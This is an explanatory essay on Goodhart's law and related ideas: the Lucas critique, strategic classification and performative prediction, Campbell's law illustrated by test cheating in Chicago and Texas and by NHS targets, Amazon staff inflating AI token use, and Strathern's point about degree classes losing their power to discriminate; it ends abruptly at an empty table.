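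An equation may pass such a test because it is stable or because the test is too weak to detect a change. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, checked this using a model economy built so that the critique mattered. His results suggest that the super exogeneity test can't detect the critique's effects in samples of the size economists usually have. If so, the refutations are much weaker evidence against the critique than they seem.

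Rudebusch thought Lindé's model economy was too unrealistic to settle the matter, so he ran a similar experiment with models closer to American data. The people in his simulated economies looked ahead to varying degrees. Halfway through each simulation, the central bank switched interest-rate rules. The rules were based on estimates of how the Federal Reserve had behaved before and after about 1980. By one estimate, in the earlier period the Fed raised interest rates by 0.8 percentage points for each extra point of inflation, and in the later period by 1.5 points. Each simulation produced 120 quarters of data under each rule. He then fitted a backward-looking model of the type Lucas had warned against and applied a Chow test, which checks whether an equation's coefficients differ before and after a given date.

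A Chow test at the usual significance level finds a break 5 per cent of the time when the coefficients have not changed. In Rudebusch's simulations of forward-looking economies, where the coefficients did change, the test detected a break about 6 per cent of the time in the median case and 16 per cent at most. The estimated coefficients moved little, so he concluded that the effect was small, not just hard to detect. When he roughly doubled the sensitivity of spending to interest rates, the highest detection rate rose to 45 per cent.

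Two of his choices favoured that conclusion. He left constant terms out of the equations, and said in a footnote that this excluded an obvious Lucas effect of changing the inflation target. In the unemployment example, only the constant term changes. He also raised the Fed's weakest responses to inflation to 1.1 points, because his simulated economies were unstable whenever the central bank raised interest rates by less than the rise in inflation.

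Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, studied the kind of shift that this adjustment removed. In their model, a central bank that responds too weakly to inflation allows many possible paths of prices and output, and the economy is more volatile. When the bank starts to respond strongly, as the Fed did at the start of the 1980s, volatility falls and the errors of any fitted equation shrink. Chow tests assume that errors are about the same size in both periods, and lose much of their power when they are not. After allowing for the change in error size, they found that the coefficients had shifted, both in simulated data and in actual US data.

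None of these economists disputes the theory, which Rudebusch calls "uncontested". They disagree about how large the effect was in US monetary policy over a few decades. The early refutations look weak after Lindé's result, and Rudebusch's experiment supports the narrower claim that moderate changes in the Fed's rule shifted the slopes of some equations only slightly. He warns that these equations may be unsuitable for judging policies outside historical experience. Britain's 1971 banking reform was such a policy.

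### Applicants who respond to the classifier

Machine-learning researchers ran into the same difficulty when organisations began to make decisions with trained models. For example, a bank trains a **classifier**, a model that sorts cases into categories, on the records of past borrowers and uses it to decide who gets a loan. Applicants then adjust the information they submit. Moritz Hardt and colleagues studied this in 2016 under the name **strategic classification**.

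The basic model is a game with two moves. The bank publishes its classifier, then each applicant chooses which features to present, weighing the benefit of a better score against the cost of changing. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, use a version in which the benefit rises in a straight line and the cost rises with the square of the change. The applicant's best choice is then

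new feature = old feature − ε × λ

The classifier's weights, written θ, are the decision-maker's rule, so they correspond to Lucas's λ. The number ε is large when the feature is easy to change. Suppose the bank's predicted risk of default rises with the number of credit lines an applicant has open, with a weight of λ = 0.5, and that ε = 2. Every applicant then closes one credit line. If the bank doubles the weight to 1, every applicant closes two.

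In this version everyone moves by the same amount, so the bank could restore its old decisions by shifting its cut-off. That no longer works if some people can change more easily than others. Ann has three credit lines and can't close any, while Bob has four and can easily close two. Once he does, he looks safer than Ann, although neither is more likely to repay than before.

By convention, these models assume that the outcome stays fixed while the features change, so every response counts as gaming. But borrowers who close credit lines might become a little safer, and a model that treats all change as manipulation would be wrong about them.

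The bank's best strategy is to choose the classifier that makes the fewest or least costly mistakes after applicants have responded to it. Economists call the result a **Stackelberg equilibrium**, after a model in which one firm moves first and the others react.

Goodhart returned to his law in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), which considers a model trained on data from a time when nobody had a reason to manipulate it, and then used on people who do. The paper connects the resulting error to two techniques that statisticians normally use to stop a model from fitting noise. **Ridge regression** penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, and **Lasso** penalises the sum of their absolute values.

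If the effort needed to manipulate a feature rises with the square of the change, people shift the feature by an amount proportional to its coefficient b, say k × b. This moves the prediction by b × kb, or kb². Added up over all features, the error is k times the sum of the squared coefficients, which is the Ridge penalty. Splitting a weight of 4 evenly across two features therefore halves the error, from 16k to 8k. Lasso corresponds to the limit where effort rises so steeply that everyone shifts a feature by about the same amount whatever its coefficient, so the error grows with b instead of b².

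The standard penalties no longer apply if the cost depends on the percentage by which people change a feature. For that case, and for costs that depend on the absolute change, Hennessy and Goodhart propose a different procedure. For each candidate set of coefficients, the analyst works out how people would manipulate their features in response, applies those changes to the clean data, and evaluates the candidate on the altered data. This follows Lucas's remedy, with the cost of manipulation as the deep parameter. The analyst needs to know that cost, which a real bank would have to estimate.

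### Stable rules and optimal rules

Gaming is only one way a prediction can change what it predicts. In the example that opens *Performative Prediction*, a bank decides that a borrower is risky and charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default without any manipulation on her part. Perdomo and colleagues call such predictions **performative** and treat strategic classification as a special case.

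Their analysis centres on a map D(λ), which gives the distribution of people and outcomes that results from using the rule λ. The **performative risk** of a rule is its average error on the data it produces. A rule is **performatively optimal** if no other rule has a lower performative risk. It is **performatively stable** if it is the best rule for the data it produces, so that retraining on those data would give the same rule.

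Their coin-flipping example can be adapted to a bank whose borrowers are half riskier and half safer. Without the bank's influence, 70 per cent of the riskier group and 30 per cent of the safer group would default (the rates are exaggerated to make the effect visible). The bank's model predicts default rates of 50 + 100λ per cent for the riskier group and 50 − 100λ per cent for the safer group, and the bank sets interest rates accordingly. Those interest rates change the actual default rates to 70 + 20λ per cent and 30 − 20λ per cent.

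| Model | λ | Predicted defaults, riskier group | Actual defaults, riskier group | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on data from before the model was used | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model's predictions come true exactly. The optimal model exaggerates the risk but has a smaller squared error, because the exaggeration drives more of the riskier borrowers into default and keeps more of the safer ones out of it, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict. "Optimal" here refers only to prediction error. If the bank's goal is to lend profitably or to treat its borrowers well, prediction error is a proxy, and the optimal model minimises it partly by changing whether borrowers default.

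### When retraining settles down

When a model goes out of date, most organisations retrain it on newer data, much as the forecasters Lucas described kept refitting their equations. This works well in the lending example. Each round of retraining sets the new λ to 0.2 plus a fifth of the old one, giving 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, which converges to the stable value of 0.25.

Retraining doesn't always lead to a stable rule. Suppose an app forecasts whether a road will be jammed, as a number between 0 and 1, and drivers stay away whenever the forecast is ½ or more. A forecast of 1 produces an empty road, so the retrained app forecasts 0. Everyone then takes the road, and the next forecast is 1. Perdomo and colleagues use the abstract form of this example to show that a stable rule may not exist. The optimal forecast is ½, which is off by ½ every time.

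They proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable rule if

ε < γ / β

The **sensitivity** ε limits how far the distribution of the data can move when the rule changes by one unit. The distance moved is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, as if both were heaps of soil. The number γ measures how sharply the average error curves upwards as the rule moves away from the best one for the current data. When γ is large, only rules close to the best one have nearly as low an error. The number β limits how quickly the slope of the error changes when either the rule or the data change.

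The proof shows that retraining two different rules multiplies the distance between them by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, each round at least halves the distance to the stable rule, and seven rounds leave less than 1 per cent of it. For any factor of 1 or more, there are problems on which retraining cycles without converging, though it may still converge on others. *Performative Prediction* also covers retraining on limited samples, where the guarantee requires ε to be less than half of γ/β and the number of samples needed grows steeply with the number of features. By its formula, halving the permitted error with ten-dimensional data takes about a thousand times as many samples.

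Retraining can converge to a bad rule. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable rule can be the worst one available, even where retraining is certain to reach it. Perdomo and colleagues showed that the stable and optimal rules are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L measures how strongly the error depends on the data, but this bound doesn't guarantee that retraining is nearly as good as optimising.

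An invented bus company runs a share λ of its full timetable. Passengers respond to the service, so demand settles at 0.75λ. The company's surplus is demand × λ − ½λ². Each year it chooses the λ that maximises this surplus at last year's demand.

| Year | Timetable | Surplus expected from last year's demand | Demand after passengers respond | Actual surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | | 0.75 | 0.25 |
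| 2 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Eventually | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each cut is right for the passengers the company had before it, but loses some of them. Here γ and β are both 1 and ε is 0.75, so the condition for convergence holds and the company converges on running no buses, even though the full timetable was the best choice. The distance bound also holds, but it is 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it rules nothing out.

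### Work since 2024

Much of the later research looks for weaker conditions or better guarantees. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) studies retraining on several past rounds of data instead of only the latest. Using two rounds multiplies the relevant bound by about 0.87, so the guarantee extends to somewhat stronger reactions. Using more than five rounds makes the guarantee narrower than using one.

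Optimal rules remain harder to find than stable ones. According to *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), most papers have pursued stability because optimality needs much stricter conditions, such as assumptions about the distribution of the data. The paper develops valid methods of statistical inference for when predictions change outcomes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, still presents the 2020 theorem as the basic result on retraining and stresses that there is no guarantee if any of its assumptions fails. For organisations that can't check such assumptions, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) offers a simple grid that compares how strongly a model changes its surroundings with how serious the changes would be.

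The evidence about real people is weaker than the mathematics. *Performative Prediction* tested retraining on real credit records, but it calculated the applicants' reactions from the formula for closing credit lines instead of observing them. The theory also assumes that the map D never changes, so using the same rule at two different times must produce the same data. The unemployment example breaks this assumption because people remember earlier inflation. Inflation of 6 per cent gives unemployment of 3 per cent in the first year and 5 per cent later. A theory that leaves out memory can describe the new equilibrium after everyone has adjusted, but it will misjudge the years before that.

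Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, consider the further problem that the people a model learns from may react differently from everyone else. An app's existing users might behave as it predicts while potential users do the opposite. In that worst case, the data appear to confirm the model while it fails in the wider population. Their error bounds show a trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning about it from the results. They also found, to their surprise, that retraining on samples the model has already distorted can improve the guarantees. They illustrated the bounds with real data on using predictions to assign people to job training.

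## Campbell's law and the corruption of social indicators

Research on strategic classification deals mostly with people who change what they submit to somebody else's model. Campbell was more interested in police officers, teachers and soldiers, who do the work an indicator is supposed to measure and often also keep the records. They can respond to a measure by changing the records, the work or both.

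According to Campbell's law, the more people use an indicator to make social decisions, the less reliable the indicator becomes as a guide and the worse the work it measures gets. Either effect can happen without the other.

One of Campbell's examples was the clearance rate, the share of reported crimes that the police solve. Suppose the police solve 20 of a town's 100 burglaries, a clearance rate of 20 per cent. If officers fail to record 20 of the complaints they can't solve, the rate rises to 25 per cent. They still catch as many burglars as before, so only the statistic is distorted. If instead they record every complaint but persuade a burglar they have caught to confess to 15 of the unsolved cases in exchange for a lighter sentence, the rate rises to 35 per cent. The burglar then spends less time in prison for admitting to 16 burglaries than he would have for admitting to one. Campbell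 took both practices from a 1966 study by Jerome Skolnick, who believed that some of these burglars were confessing to crimes they had not committed. If so, the police also stop looking for the real culprits.

### Campbell's examples and remedies

Campbell took his evidence seriously but called it "predominantly anecdotal". The closest he came to a comparison was between voting and census figures in Chicago. Elaborate precautions protected the voting and very few protected the census, yet people distrusted the voting figures and trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions. This suggests that how a number is used can matter more than the safeguards around it, although he was comparing reputations, not measured errors.

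Campbell's school example came from Texarkana, where private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind. Their pay depended on how much each child's test score rose, and they turned out to be teaching the answers to questions on the final test. The contractors defended this by saying that everyone had agreed to define the goal as a higher score on that test.

During the Vietnam War, early estimates of enemy casualties were so large that nobody believed them, so the US military sought a more cautious figure by counting only the bodies left on the battlefield. But commanders also used the count to judge battalions, and having bodies to report became a goal alongside controlling territory. Campbell blamed this pressure for Lieutenant William Calley's part in the My Lai massacre of Vietnamese civilians. He cited no evidence about Calley's motives, and a massacre is unlikely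 to have a single cause. The pressure he described would still have damaged both the count and the conduct of the war, because a body count does not show who was a combatant.

Campbell wanted permanent checks against the corruption of indicators, like those in two earlier experiments. An outside evaluator had uncovered the coaching in Texarkana, and the Seattle teachers' union had acted as watchdog in a later experiment of the same kind. He also wanted researchers to study indicators that seemed fairly resistant to distortion, such as the cost-of-living index. Like many others, he assumed that using several imperfect indicators would help, though he noted that a 1956 essay on performance measures had expressed doubt about this.

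Campbell's most radical suggestion was that researchers should refuse to evaluate individual people, such as administrators, pupils or welfare recipients, and compare only policies and programmes. He thought this was morally right, but admitted that it was also partly cowardice, because people whose careers are at stake can sabotage an evaluation. This remedy reduces the motive to corrupt the indicator rather than making corruption harder. Governments have mostly done the opposite since then.

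### Four ways to raise a number

Campbell's cases include at least four ways of making an indicator look better, with different consequences for the goal.

| Method | Is the record accurate? | Effect on the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying records | No | None directly, but later decisions rest on a false figure |
| Reclassifying cases | Single entries may fit the rules, but totals no longer compare with earlier ones | None directly, unless the category decides how someone is treated |
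| Choosing easier cases | Yes | People who most need the service may go without |
| Narrowing the work | Yes | Whatever the measure leaves out gets less attention |

According to Campbell, President Nixon's well-publicised crackdown on crime mainly affected the crime statistics, because police left some crimes unrecorded and downgraded others to less serious categories.

Choosing easier cases is harder to detect because every entry is true. Campbell described an employment office that rated its staff by the number of people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the clients who were easiest to place, a practice known as **creaming**. Suppose such an office can help 100 people a month, and its help raises the share of easy clients who find work from 60 to 80 per cent and the share of hard clients from 4 to 34 per cent.

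| Clients the office helps | Placements (M) | Jobs that depended on the office (G) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 easy, 50 hard | 57 | 25 |
| 100 easy | 80 | 20 |

Placements rise by 23, but the office does less good than before. An auditor who checked every placement would find the figures accurate.

Soviet factories narrowed their production to suit the measure planners used. When planners judged a nail factory by the weight of its output, it made only the largest nails, and when they judged it by the number of nails, it made only the smallest. Its customers needed nails of various sizes, so the factory could report its output accurately and still fail to supply what they needed.

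### Cheating and coaching in schools

Campbell called achievement tests "highly corruptible indicators", but he knew little about how often people corrupted them. Jacob and Levitt made the first systematic estimate in *Rotten Apples* (2003), using pupils' answers to every question on a standardised test in Chicago's public schools from 1993 to 2000. The data covered about 1,000 classrooms per grade each year.

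They looked for two signs of cheating by teachers or administrators. One was a class whose scores jumped and then did badly the next year, since altered answers don't teach anybody anything. They ranked each class's average gain from 0 (smallest) to 1 (largest) and calculated

suspicion = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class whose gain ranks 0.95 this year and 0.10 next year scores 1.71. If a gifted teacher produced the first gain, the pupils should keep most of what they learned, and their gain next year might rank around 0.50, giving a score of only 1.15.

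The other sign was a suspicious pattern of answers. A teacher might fill in the same run of answers for half the class, or correct the hard questions and leave mistakes in the easy ones. The two signs were largely unrelated in ordinary classrooms, but a jump and fall in scores was much more common in classes with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt treated this excess as cheating, and estimated that it occurred in 3.4 to 5.6 per cent of classrooms each year on at least one of four tests, depending on where they set the thresholds.

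This is probably an underestimate. When Jacob and Levitt altered real answer sheets to imitate a teacher who corrects six answers for half the class, their method caught the change less than 60 per cent of the time. It mistook a good teacher whose students made equally large gains for a cheat in only 2 per cent of cases. They also didn't count teachers who seemed to have filled in blank answers at random, a practice that was apparently common.

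In 2002 the school system let them test the method. The system retested more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the original test, under conditions that prevented cheating. The table gives the average gain since the previous year, in points on the test's scale.

| Classrooms | Reading, original test | Reading, retest | Maths, original test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
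| Suspected of hiding poor teaching | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| Chosen at random (subjects combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 | 14.5 | 12.2 |

On the retest, the classes whose teachers had most likely cheated lost most of their extra gains, while those with apparently good teachers kept nearly all of theirs. The gains that remained in the first group were close to the Chicago average on the original test, which was 14.3 points in reading and 16.9 in maths. These pupils had therefore learned about as much as anyone else, and the cheating had distorted their scores without any visible loss of learning. In classes whose teachers were suspected of cheating to hide poor teaching, pupils had made about half the normal progress. The cheating may not have caused this, but it hid the evidence that these children needed help.

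Jacob and Levitt also tested whether cheating rose with the stakes, as Campbell's law predicts. From 1996 Chicago put a school on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of its pupils reached national norms in reading, and it began to hold back pupils in some grades who failed to meet minimum scores. Cheating then rose in low-achieving classrooms but not in average or high-achieving ones, whose pupils were at little risk of falling short. In a class one standard deviation below average, one policy raised the probability of cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points and the other by 0.65, compared with an overall rate of 1.1 per cent. These increases are large given that the city did not close and restaff any elementary school on probation in those years.

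Teachers can also raise scores without breaking any rules. Texas used its state test, the TAAS, to decide who could graduate from high school and to evaluate teachers and schools. Scores rose so fast in the 1990s that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests a national sample of pupils and doesn't affect anyone's job or diploma.

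Klein and colleagues reported gains as **effect sizes**, the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation. Between 1994 and 1998, reading scores of Texan fourth graders rose by 0.13 to 0.15 on the NAEP, depending on ethnic group, and by 0.31 to 0.49 on the TAAS. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.15 would move an average pupil to about the 56th percentile of the earlier year, and a gain of 0.49 to about the 69th. Pupils across the country improved on the NAEP by about as much as those in Texas, except in fourth-grade maths, where Texas clearly gained more. The TAAS exaggerated that gain as well.

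The two tests also gave different results for the gap in reading scores between white and black students. On the NAEP, the gap among fourth graders in 1998 was one standard deviation and had grown slightly over four years. On the TAAS, the state's own test, it was about half as large and shrinking fast, so a state that relied on the TAAS would have missed the slight widening.

In a separate study, Klein and colleagues gave three other tests to about 2,000 pupils in 20 Texas schools. A school's average should be steadier than one pupil's score, so correlations between tests usually rise when researchers compare schools instead of pupils. Correlations among the three tests did rise, to between 0.71 and 0.88 across schools. But their correlations with the TAAS fell from about 0.5 across pupils to between −0.07 and 0.21 across schools. The TAAS, which Texas was using to judge schools, was therefore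 nearly useless for telling which of these schools were better at teaching what the other tests measured. The researchers acknowledged that 20 schools from one region were too few to show that this was true of the whole state.

They did not know why the tests diverged, but they thought one plausible explanation was drilling on the TAAS, whose questions were very similar from year to year. They also thought it plausible that schools with many poor and minority pupils drilled more. Pupils have less reason to try hard on the NAEP, but a constant lack of effort shouldn't affect the trend. The NAEP also covers somewhat different material, but that seems unlikely to explain why gains on the TAAS were several times as large. Another study from RAND, the same research institute, had just praised Texas for its NAEP results. The two studies conflict less directly than Education Next's *RAND versus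 RAND* suggests. The other study compared states after adjusting for their pupils' backgrounds, and Texas could do well by that standard even if its own test exaggerated the improvement.

The Texas figures are good evidence for Campbell's claim that using an indicator to make decisions tends to corrupt the indicator. They are weak evidence for his claim that it also distorts the work being measured, because reading and maths did not get worse on the NAEP. But if schools took the time for drilling from history or art, a test of reading and maths would not show the loss.

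### Hospital targets in England

English hospitals provide evidence both for and against Campbell's law. From 2000 the government set strict targets for the National Health Service (NHS) and published annual star ratings of hospitals and ambulance services. Managers whose hospitals did badly could lose their jobs, so critics called the regime "targets and terror".

Reported performance improved sharply. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004. Some ambulance services had been reaching only 40 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but after the eight-minute response became a key target, even the worst service reached nearly 70 per cent.

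Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood (2006) pointed out that when an organisation reports meeting a target, there are four possible explanations. All may be well. The service may have improved where it was measured and deteriorated elsewhere. Staff may have met the target in ways that defeated its purpose. Or they may have missed the target and manipulated the data. The government could not tell which explanation was true because nobody systematically audited the figures, most of which came from the organisations being assessed.

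Partial inquiries found examples of every kind of gaming. A third of ambulance services had "corrected" some response times to under eight minutes, which left a spike in the data just below the limit. Services also disagreed about what counted as life-threatening, with the share of such calls ranging from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent. As a result, some patients in urgent need waited behind less serious cases that had a higher classification. Some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them beds to meet a target for admitting patients to a bed within 12 hours.

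Other practices delayed care. Some hospitals kept patients outside in ambulances until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entry, so those ambulances could not answer other calls. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover.

Patient surveys give a rough idea of how exaggerated the official figures were. In 2002–03, most hospitals reported seeing at least 90 per cent of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients said this had happened to them. Two years later the official figure was 96 per cent and the patients' figure 77 per cent. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but if they do so to the same extent each year, the service did improve, though not to the level that hospitals reported.

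The best evidence that a target helped comes from waits for planned treatment, such as hip replacements. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared England with Scotland, which has a similar tax-funded health service but did not adopt the regime. England's maximum wait was 18 months in early 2001 and was due to fall in steps to six months by the end of 2005. Scotland kept a maximum of 12 months until 2003–04, with little enforcement.

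They used a **difference-in-differences** design, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group of interest. If average waits had fallen by 20 days in England and by 7 in Scotland (invented figures), the estimated effect would be a 13-day reduction. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed waits equally in both countries.

Propper and colleagues estimated that the targets cut the average wait by 13 days, and the longest waits by much more. English hospitals also treated more planned cases, so they had not shortened waits by turning people away. The researchers found no apparent loss of emergency care, no sign that hospitals were reordering patients to meet the targets, and no decline in the quality of care, which rose by some measures. Hospitals did remove patients from the waiting list, or suspend them from it for a time, so that they didn't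 count. On the measures available, this did not seem to harm anyone's health.

The design can't separate the effect of the targets from the effects of other changes that happened only in England. The King's Fund's *Strategies to reduce waiting times for elective care* links the shorter waits of the 2000s to several activities, including increasing the supply of care. Scotland, the comparison, was also reorganising its health service at the time. Propper and colleagues tried to address this by checking that English hospitals under more pressure from the targets responded in the same way. Their companion paper, *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), found that the comparison was sensitive to the choice between published and unpublished data, but England's share of long waits fell relative to Scotland's with either.

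In *Targets alone will not solve the NHS backlog*, a commentary for the Institute for Government, Nick Davies refers to good evidence that the four-hour emergency target substantially reduced mortality. This would be a strong point in the target's favour, because the target did not measure deaths and hospitals can't reclassify them as easily as they can reclassify trolleys.

### Why some targets help

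Bevan and Hood reached a gloomier conclusion than Propper and colleagues about the same regime, largely because they asked whether the reported figures were reliable, while Propper and colleagues asked whether patients waited less and whether other patients were worse off as a result. A hospital can treat people sooner and also exaggerate the improvement. Campbell's claim that indicators become corrupted can therefore hold even when his claim that the work itself is distorted does not.

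Targets may have worked better in the hospitals than in the schools partly because patients want a shorter wait for its own sake, whereas a test score matters mainly as evidence of what a pupil knows. A manager who really shortens waits has therefore achieved part of the goal, but a teacher who really raises scores may only have coached the class for the test. Waiting time is still only part of good care, as the delayed eye patients found.

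It also helps if people can meet the target honestly. English waits were very long, there was wide agreement that they should fall, and hospitals were able to treat more patients. Propper and colleagues cite an argument by Friedman and Kelman that a prominent target can give staff a shared mission. In Chicago, cheating rose in the low-achieving classrooms, where teachers would have had the hardest time reaching the required scores honestly.

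Cheating also depends on opportunity. Chicago's teachers and administrators collected the answer sheets and cleaned up stray pencil marks before sending them off, and ambulance services reported their own response times. Jacob and Levitt found that cheating was 65 per cent less likely in mixed-grade classes, probably because the teacher would have had to handle two different tests. It was about 50 per cent more likely where teachers tested their own pupils, which supports Campbell's remedy of having outsiders do the measuring. That remedy would not stop an employment office from creaming, because the office's figures are accurate.

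These explanations rest on a few cases, and none of the studies varied the conditions independently. A target that works at first may also stop working. Bevan and Hood warn that honest managers who see others prosper by gaming may start gaming too.

### Staff who inflate their AI usage

In 2026 some technology companies tried to encourage AI use by counting **tokens**, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write. A token is about three quarters of a word, and companies usually pay by the token. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said something was wrong if an engineer on $500,000 a year wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens.

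Amazon set a target for more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI every week and began ranking employees' token use on internal leaderboards. In May the Financial Times reported that staff were running unnecessary tasks on MeshClaw, an internal tool for building AI agents, to raise their totals. The practice became known as "tokenmaxxing". The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* quotes one employee from that report, who said "some people are just using MeshClaw to maximise their token usage". According to The Week's *Tokenmaxxing*, an employee at Meta built a leaderboard that awarded titles such as "Cache Wizard". That leaderboard has since been taken down.

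Amazon's official policy tells managers not to consider token use when they evaluate staff, but employees said that managers were looking at it anyway. As in Chicago, people seem to have responded to a fairly mild incentive. The Amazon story rests on three anonymous employees, so we cannot tell from it how common the practice was. Maruccia claims in *Amazon employees are inflating AI usage to top leaderboards and impress managers* that the company was actively encouraging staff to inflate the figures, but the employees he cites describe only pressure to use the tools.

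Nobody had to falsify anything, since the tokens were real and the leaderboards presumably counted them correctly, much as Soviet planners could count nails. But tokens cost money, so a company that rewards their use pays directly for the gaming. *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that by July many companies were turning against the idea because their bills had risen without a similar rise in productivity. A consultant at Bain gave the example of a firm that spends $200 a month on each of 20,000 developers, or $4 million a month in total. She said that token costs at her firm's clients had been doubling almost every other month. Some of that growth must have come from useful work, but a token count can't show how much. In the autumn, WOAI's *Amazon Warns Their Workers to Stop "Tokenmaxxing" Padding Their Ai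 Usage* (2026) reported that Amazon was telling its employees to stop.

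## Strathern's restatement and the loss of a measure's power to discriminate

Employees who run pointless tasks to raise their token counts are gaming a measure. Strathern's version of the law also covers measures that fail without gaming. When nearly everyone meets a standard, even honestly, an observer learns little from hearing that a particular person met it.

### From Hoskin's sentence to Strathern's

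The popular wording of Goodhart's law began in a book chapter on the history of accountability, *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (Hoskin, 1996), which stated the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Hoskin replaced Goodhart's statistical regularities with measures and targets, and allowed no exceptions.

Goodhart had attributed the law to changes in banking, but Hoskin called it the inevitable corollary of accountability. He considered accountability a modern invention and distinguished it from responsibility. A responsible person answers for particular duties and takes care of what an owner has entrusted to them, and people could be responsible in this sense long before anyone scored them.

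Strathern (1997) changed Hoskin's wording only slightly, from a measure that becomes bad to one that "ceases to be a good measure". In her next sentence, which people who quote her often leave out, she explained what she meant by good. British universities award most honours degrees in four classes: a first, an upper second (2:1), a lower second (2:2) and a third. The more people come to expect a 2:1, she wrote, "the poorer it becomes as a discriminator of individual performances". Without that sentence, readers could take a "good measure" to be one that is accurate, hard to fake or useful for making decisions, but she meant more narrowly that the grade becomes worse at telling one student from another.

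The sentence comes from an argument about audit in *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper Strathern adapted from a lecture she gave at Girton College, Cambridge, in March 1997. Five years earlier, the Committee of Vice-Chancellors and Principals had carried out an "Academic Audit" of the university. According to the paper's abstract, such audits looked less at students' education than at what institutions did to provide it.

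Strathern was interested in how a description turns into a norm. An examination mark describes how well a student did. Once a 2:1 is the usual result, students, parents and employers start to treat it as the result a student ought to get, and a 2:2 starts to look like a failure. Following Hoskin, Strathern called this a conflation of "is" and "ought". Strathern and Hoskin traced it to around 1800, soon after a 1792 proposal to mark examinations with numbers. Numbers make this step easier because anyone who can measure a performance can also ask for a higher figure next year.

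*The Tyranny of Transparency* (Strathern, 2000) says "everyone knows" that university audits really test how amenable academics are to being audited, although they appear to test how productive academics are. If so, an audit can still give departments very different scores, but the differences reflect the wrong quality.

### Eight students and one threshold

A hypothetical class of eight students shows how a grade can stop distinguishing between them even when nobody cheats. Marks run from 0 to 100, and the grade boundaries are 40 for a third, 50 for a 2:2, 60 for a 2:1 and 70 for a first. Each student scores three points above or below the mark their knowledge merits, depending on luck.

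At first, students study as much as they like. Then a 2:1 becomes the expected result. The six students who know too little to be sure of a 2:1 study only until they would score just above 60 even with bad luck. The two strongest were already safe, so they study as much as before.

| Students | Knowledge before | Marks before | Classes before | Knowledge after | Marks after | Classes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
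| Two weakest | 46 | 43, 49 | third, third | 64 | 61, 67 | 2:1, 2:1 |
| Next two | 54 | 51, 57 | 2:2, 2:2 | 64 | 61, 67 | 2:1, 2:1 |
| Next two | 62 | 59, 65 | 2:2, 2:1 | 64 | 61, 67 | 2:1, 2:1 |
| Two strongest | 70 | 67, 73 | 2:1, first | 70 | 67, 73 | 2:1, first |

The examiners are as strict as ever, and average knowledge rises from 58 to 65.5. But of the 28 possible pairs among the eight students, the number with different degree classes falls from 23 to 7.

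The exact marks also become less informative. When luck is unrelated to knowledge, the correlation between marks and knowledge follows from this formula:

correlation² = variance of knowledge / (variance of knowledge + variance of luck)

The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 9 for luck both before and after the change. For knowledge it falls from 80 to 6.75, because six of the students now know the same amount. Differences in knowledge therefore account for 90 per cent of the variation in marks before the change and only 43 per cent after it, and the correlation between knowledge and marks drops from 0.95 to 0.65. The exam is as accurate as before for each student, but the students now differ less in knowledge, so luck accounts for a larger share of the differences in their marks.

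An employer who hires at random from graduates with at least a 2:1 is now slightly worse off. Three students used to qualify, and their average knowledge was 67.3. Now all eight qualify, and the average is 65.5, although no student knows less than before.

Lenient marking can produce much the same list of degree classes. Suppose the students learn nothing extra and the examiners add 17 points to every mark. Again all eight get a 2:1 or better, including five firsts. But the correlation between marks and knowledge stays at 0.95 (it didn't change for the drilled pupils either), so an employer who asks for the marks can still rank the graduates just as well. The employer couldn't do this if the marks were bunched at the top of the scale, as scores are on AI benchmarks where most models score close to the maximum.

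### Degree classes in England

The Office for Students, which regulates English universities, counts how many graduates receive each class of degree. The first four rows below come from its *Analysis of degree classifications over time* (2026), which covers full-time British students at 142 universities and colleges. The last two rows are calculated from those shares. For example, 67.5 per cent of graduates in 2010–11 had at least a 2:1, so the chance that exactly one of two randomly chosen graduates did was 2 × 0.675 × 0.325, or 44 per cent.

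| | 2010–11 | 2020–21 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
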